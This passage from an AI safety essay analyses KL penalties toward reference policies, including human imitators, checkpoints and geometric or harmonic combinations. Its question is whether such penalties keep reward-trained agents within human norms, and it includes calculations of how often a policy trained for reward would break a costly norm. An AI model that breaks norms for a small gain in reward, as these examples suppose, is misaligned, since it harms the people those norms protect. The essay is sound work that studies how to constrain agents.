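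### Several references at once

Each of these candidates has a different weakness, so designers might penalise departures from several at the same time. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives what happens. If the penalty is a weighted sum of KL(π‖π_i), with weights w_i that add up to 1, the result is the same as for a single reference

π_ref(y) ∝ π_1(y)^w₁ · π_2(y)^w₂ · …

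This is a weighted geometric mean, so it gives a response zero probability if any one of the references does. When the references come first in the divergence, as in AlphaZero's search, the combined reference is an ordinary weighted average, which gives a response zero probability only if all of them do.

A veto requires a probability of exactly zero, which neural networks almost never produce, so designers who want one are unlikely to get it. The table combines, with equal weights, a human-imitating policy that is safe but unskilled and a checkpoint that is skilled but less safe. It includes a harmonic mean, from an approximation that Le and colleagues used before the exact solution was known.

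| Reference policy | Harmful | Useful | Useful episodes per harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-imitating policy | 0.0001% | 1% | 10,000 |
| Checkpoint | 1% | 50% | 50 |
| Geometric mean | 0.013% | 9.2% | 707 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.0003% | 2.9% | 9,800 |
| Ordinary average | 0.5% | 25.5% | 51 |

The geometric mean is a much less safe reference than the human-imitating policy alone, because adding a second reference while keeping the total penalty strength the same weakens the penalty for departing from the first. Suppose the harm earns the maximum reward, everything else earns the minimum, and R/β is 10. The trained policy then causes harm in 2.2% of episodes with the human-imitating reference alone, but in 74% with the geometric mean.

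The harmonic mean does better here because the smallest probability dominates it, so the approximation is safer than the exact solution. The pessimistic imitator goes further and uses the smallest probability itself. Designers who want a low probability under any one reference to block an action should combine the policies in one of these ways before applying the penalty, instead of adding separate penalties with weights that sum to 1.

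### Whether such an agent is still trained from scratch

All these references except the tested checkpoint contain human behaviour or depend on a human adviser. An agent whose reference relies on humans in this way is, strictly speaking, no longer trained from scratch. More importantly, the penalty seems to undermine the reason for training agents from scratch. Silver and Sutton expect experience to take agents beyond what human data can teach, but a penalty for departing from human behaviour seems to restore that limit.

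One reply is that an agent can learn norms from the reference policy and skill from the reward. The self-play cars that learned to share the road from half an hour of recorded driving support this, as do Diplodocus, the Hanabi agents and the robot that became faster than the people who corrected it.

A KL penalty doesn't distinguish norms from skills. If people make a brilliant move and a cruel one equally rarely, the penalty for each is the same. Combining the penalty with a reward works best for norms that don't affect the reward, such as which side of the road to drive on. Driving on either side earns the same reward, so a tiny penalty is enough to make the agent follow the human convention, and it leaves the agent free to improve in other ways.

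Many of the norms that matter for safety put an agent at a disadvantage. A car that waits for pedestrians arrives later, and an agent that respects privacy has less information. Suppose that breaking a norm earns just 0.01 more reward and β is 0.0001, as in Diplodocus. Training then multiplies the odds of breaking it by exp(100), or about 3 × 10⁴³. The agent would keep following the norm only if the reference practically never breaks it. A penalty with β = 0.1 would protect the norm, but it would also discourage unfamiliar skills.

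Designers could apply the penalty only to the parts of behaviour that norms govern, such as a car's distance from pedestrians, and leave the rest to the reward. They would have to list those parts in advance, which is easier than writing a complete reward because they don't have to specify the right distance, but they could still leave something out.

### Where no human has been

An agent that exceeds human ability will reach situations for which there is no human behaviour to copy. There, a policy trained to imitate people may choose uniformly among actions, commit to a guess or favour some simple pattern. In any of these cases, the penalty no longer holds the agent to human norms, even though the KL term in the objective looks the same to the designers.

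If its assumptions hold, the pessimistic imitator is the only candidate that reliably detects the problem, because differences between its models' predictions trigger a request for help. But the person may not be able to help. Someone asked to choose the fortieth step of a plan that nobody understands can only say what he would do in that position, which may ruin the plan or cause an accident. Cohen and colleagues accept this limit. They aim for somewhat superhuman performance that isn't catastrophic, and say they have no route to the highest levels.

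The same difficulty arises with Kosoy's adviser through ε, the minimum probability that the adviser takes the best action. If ε falls from 1% to one in a million, the limit on the number of delegated moves grows by a factor of up to 1,000. If no person would ever take the best action, ε is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. The agent can then either follow its adviser's example, which limits it to actions a person might take, or act without that example.

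A tested checkpoint is the only reference that has acted in situations unfamiliar to any human. A KL penalty toward it can keep the next policy close to behavior that has worked there without causing any harm that the tests detect. But the designers wrote those tests, so in these situations the reference protects only against harms that people thought to look for.
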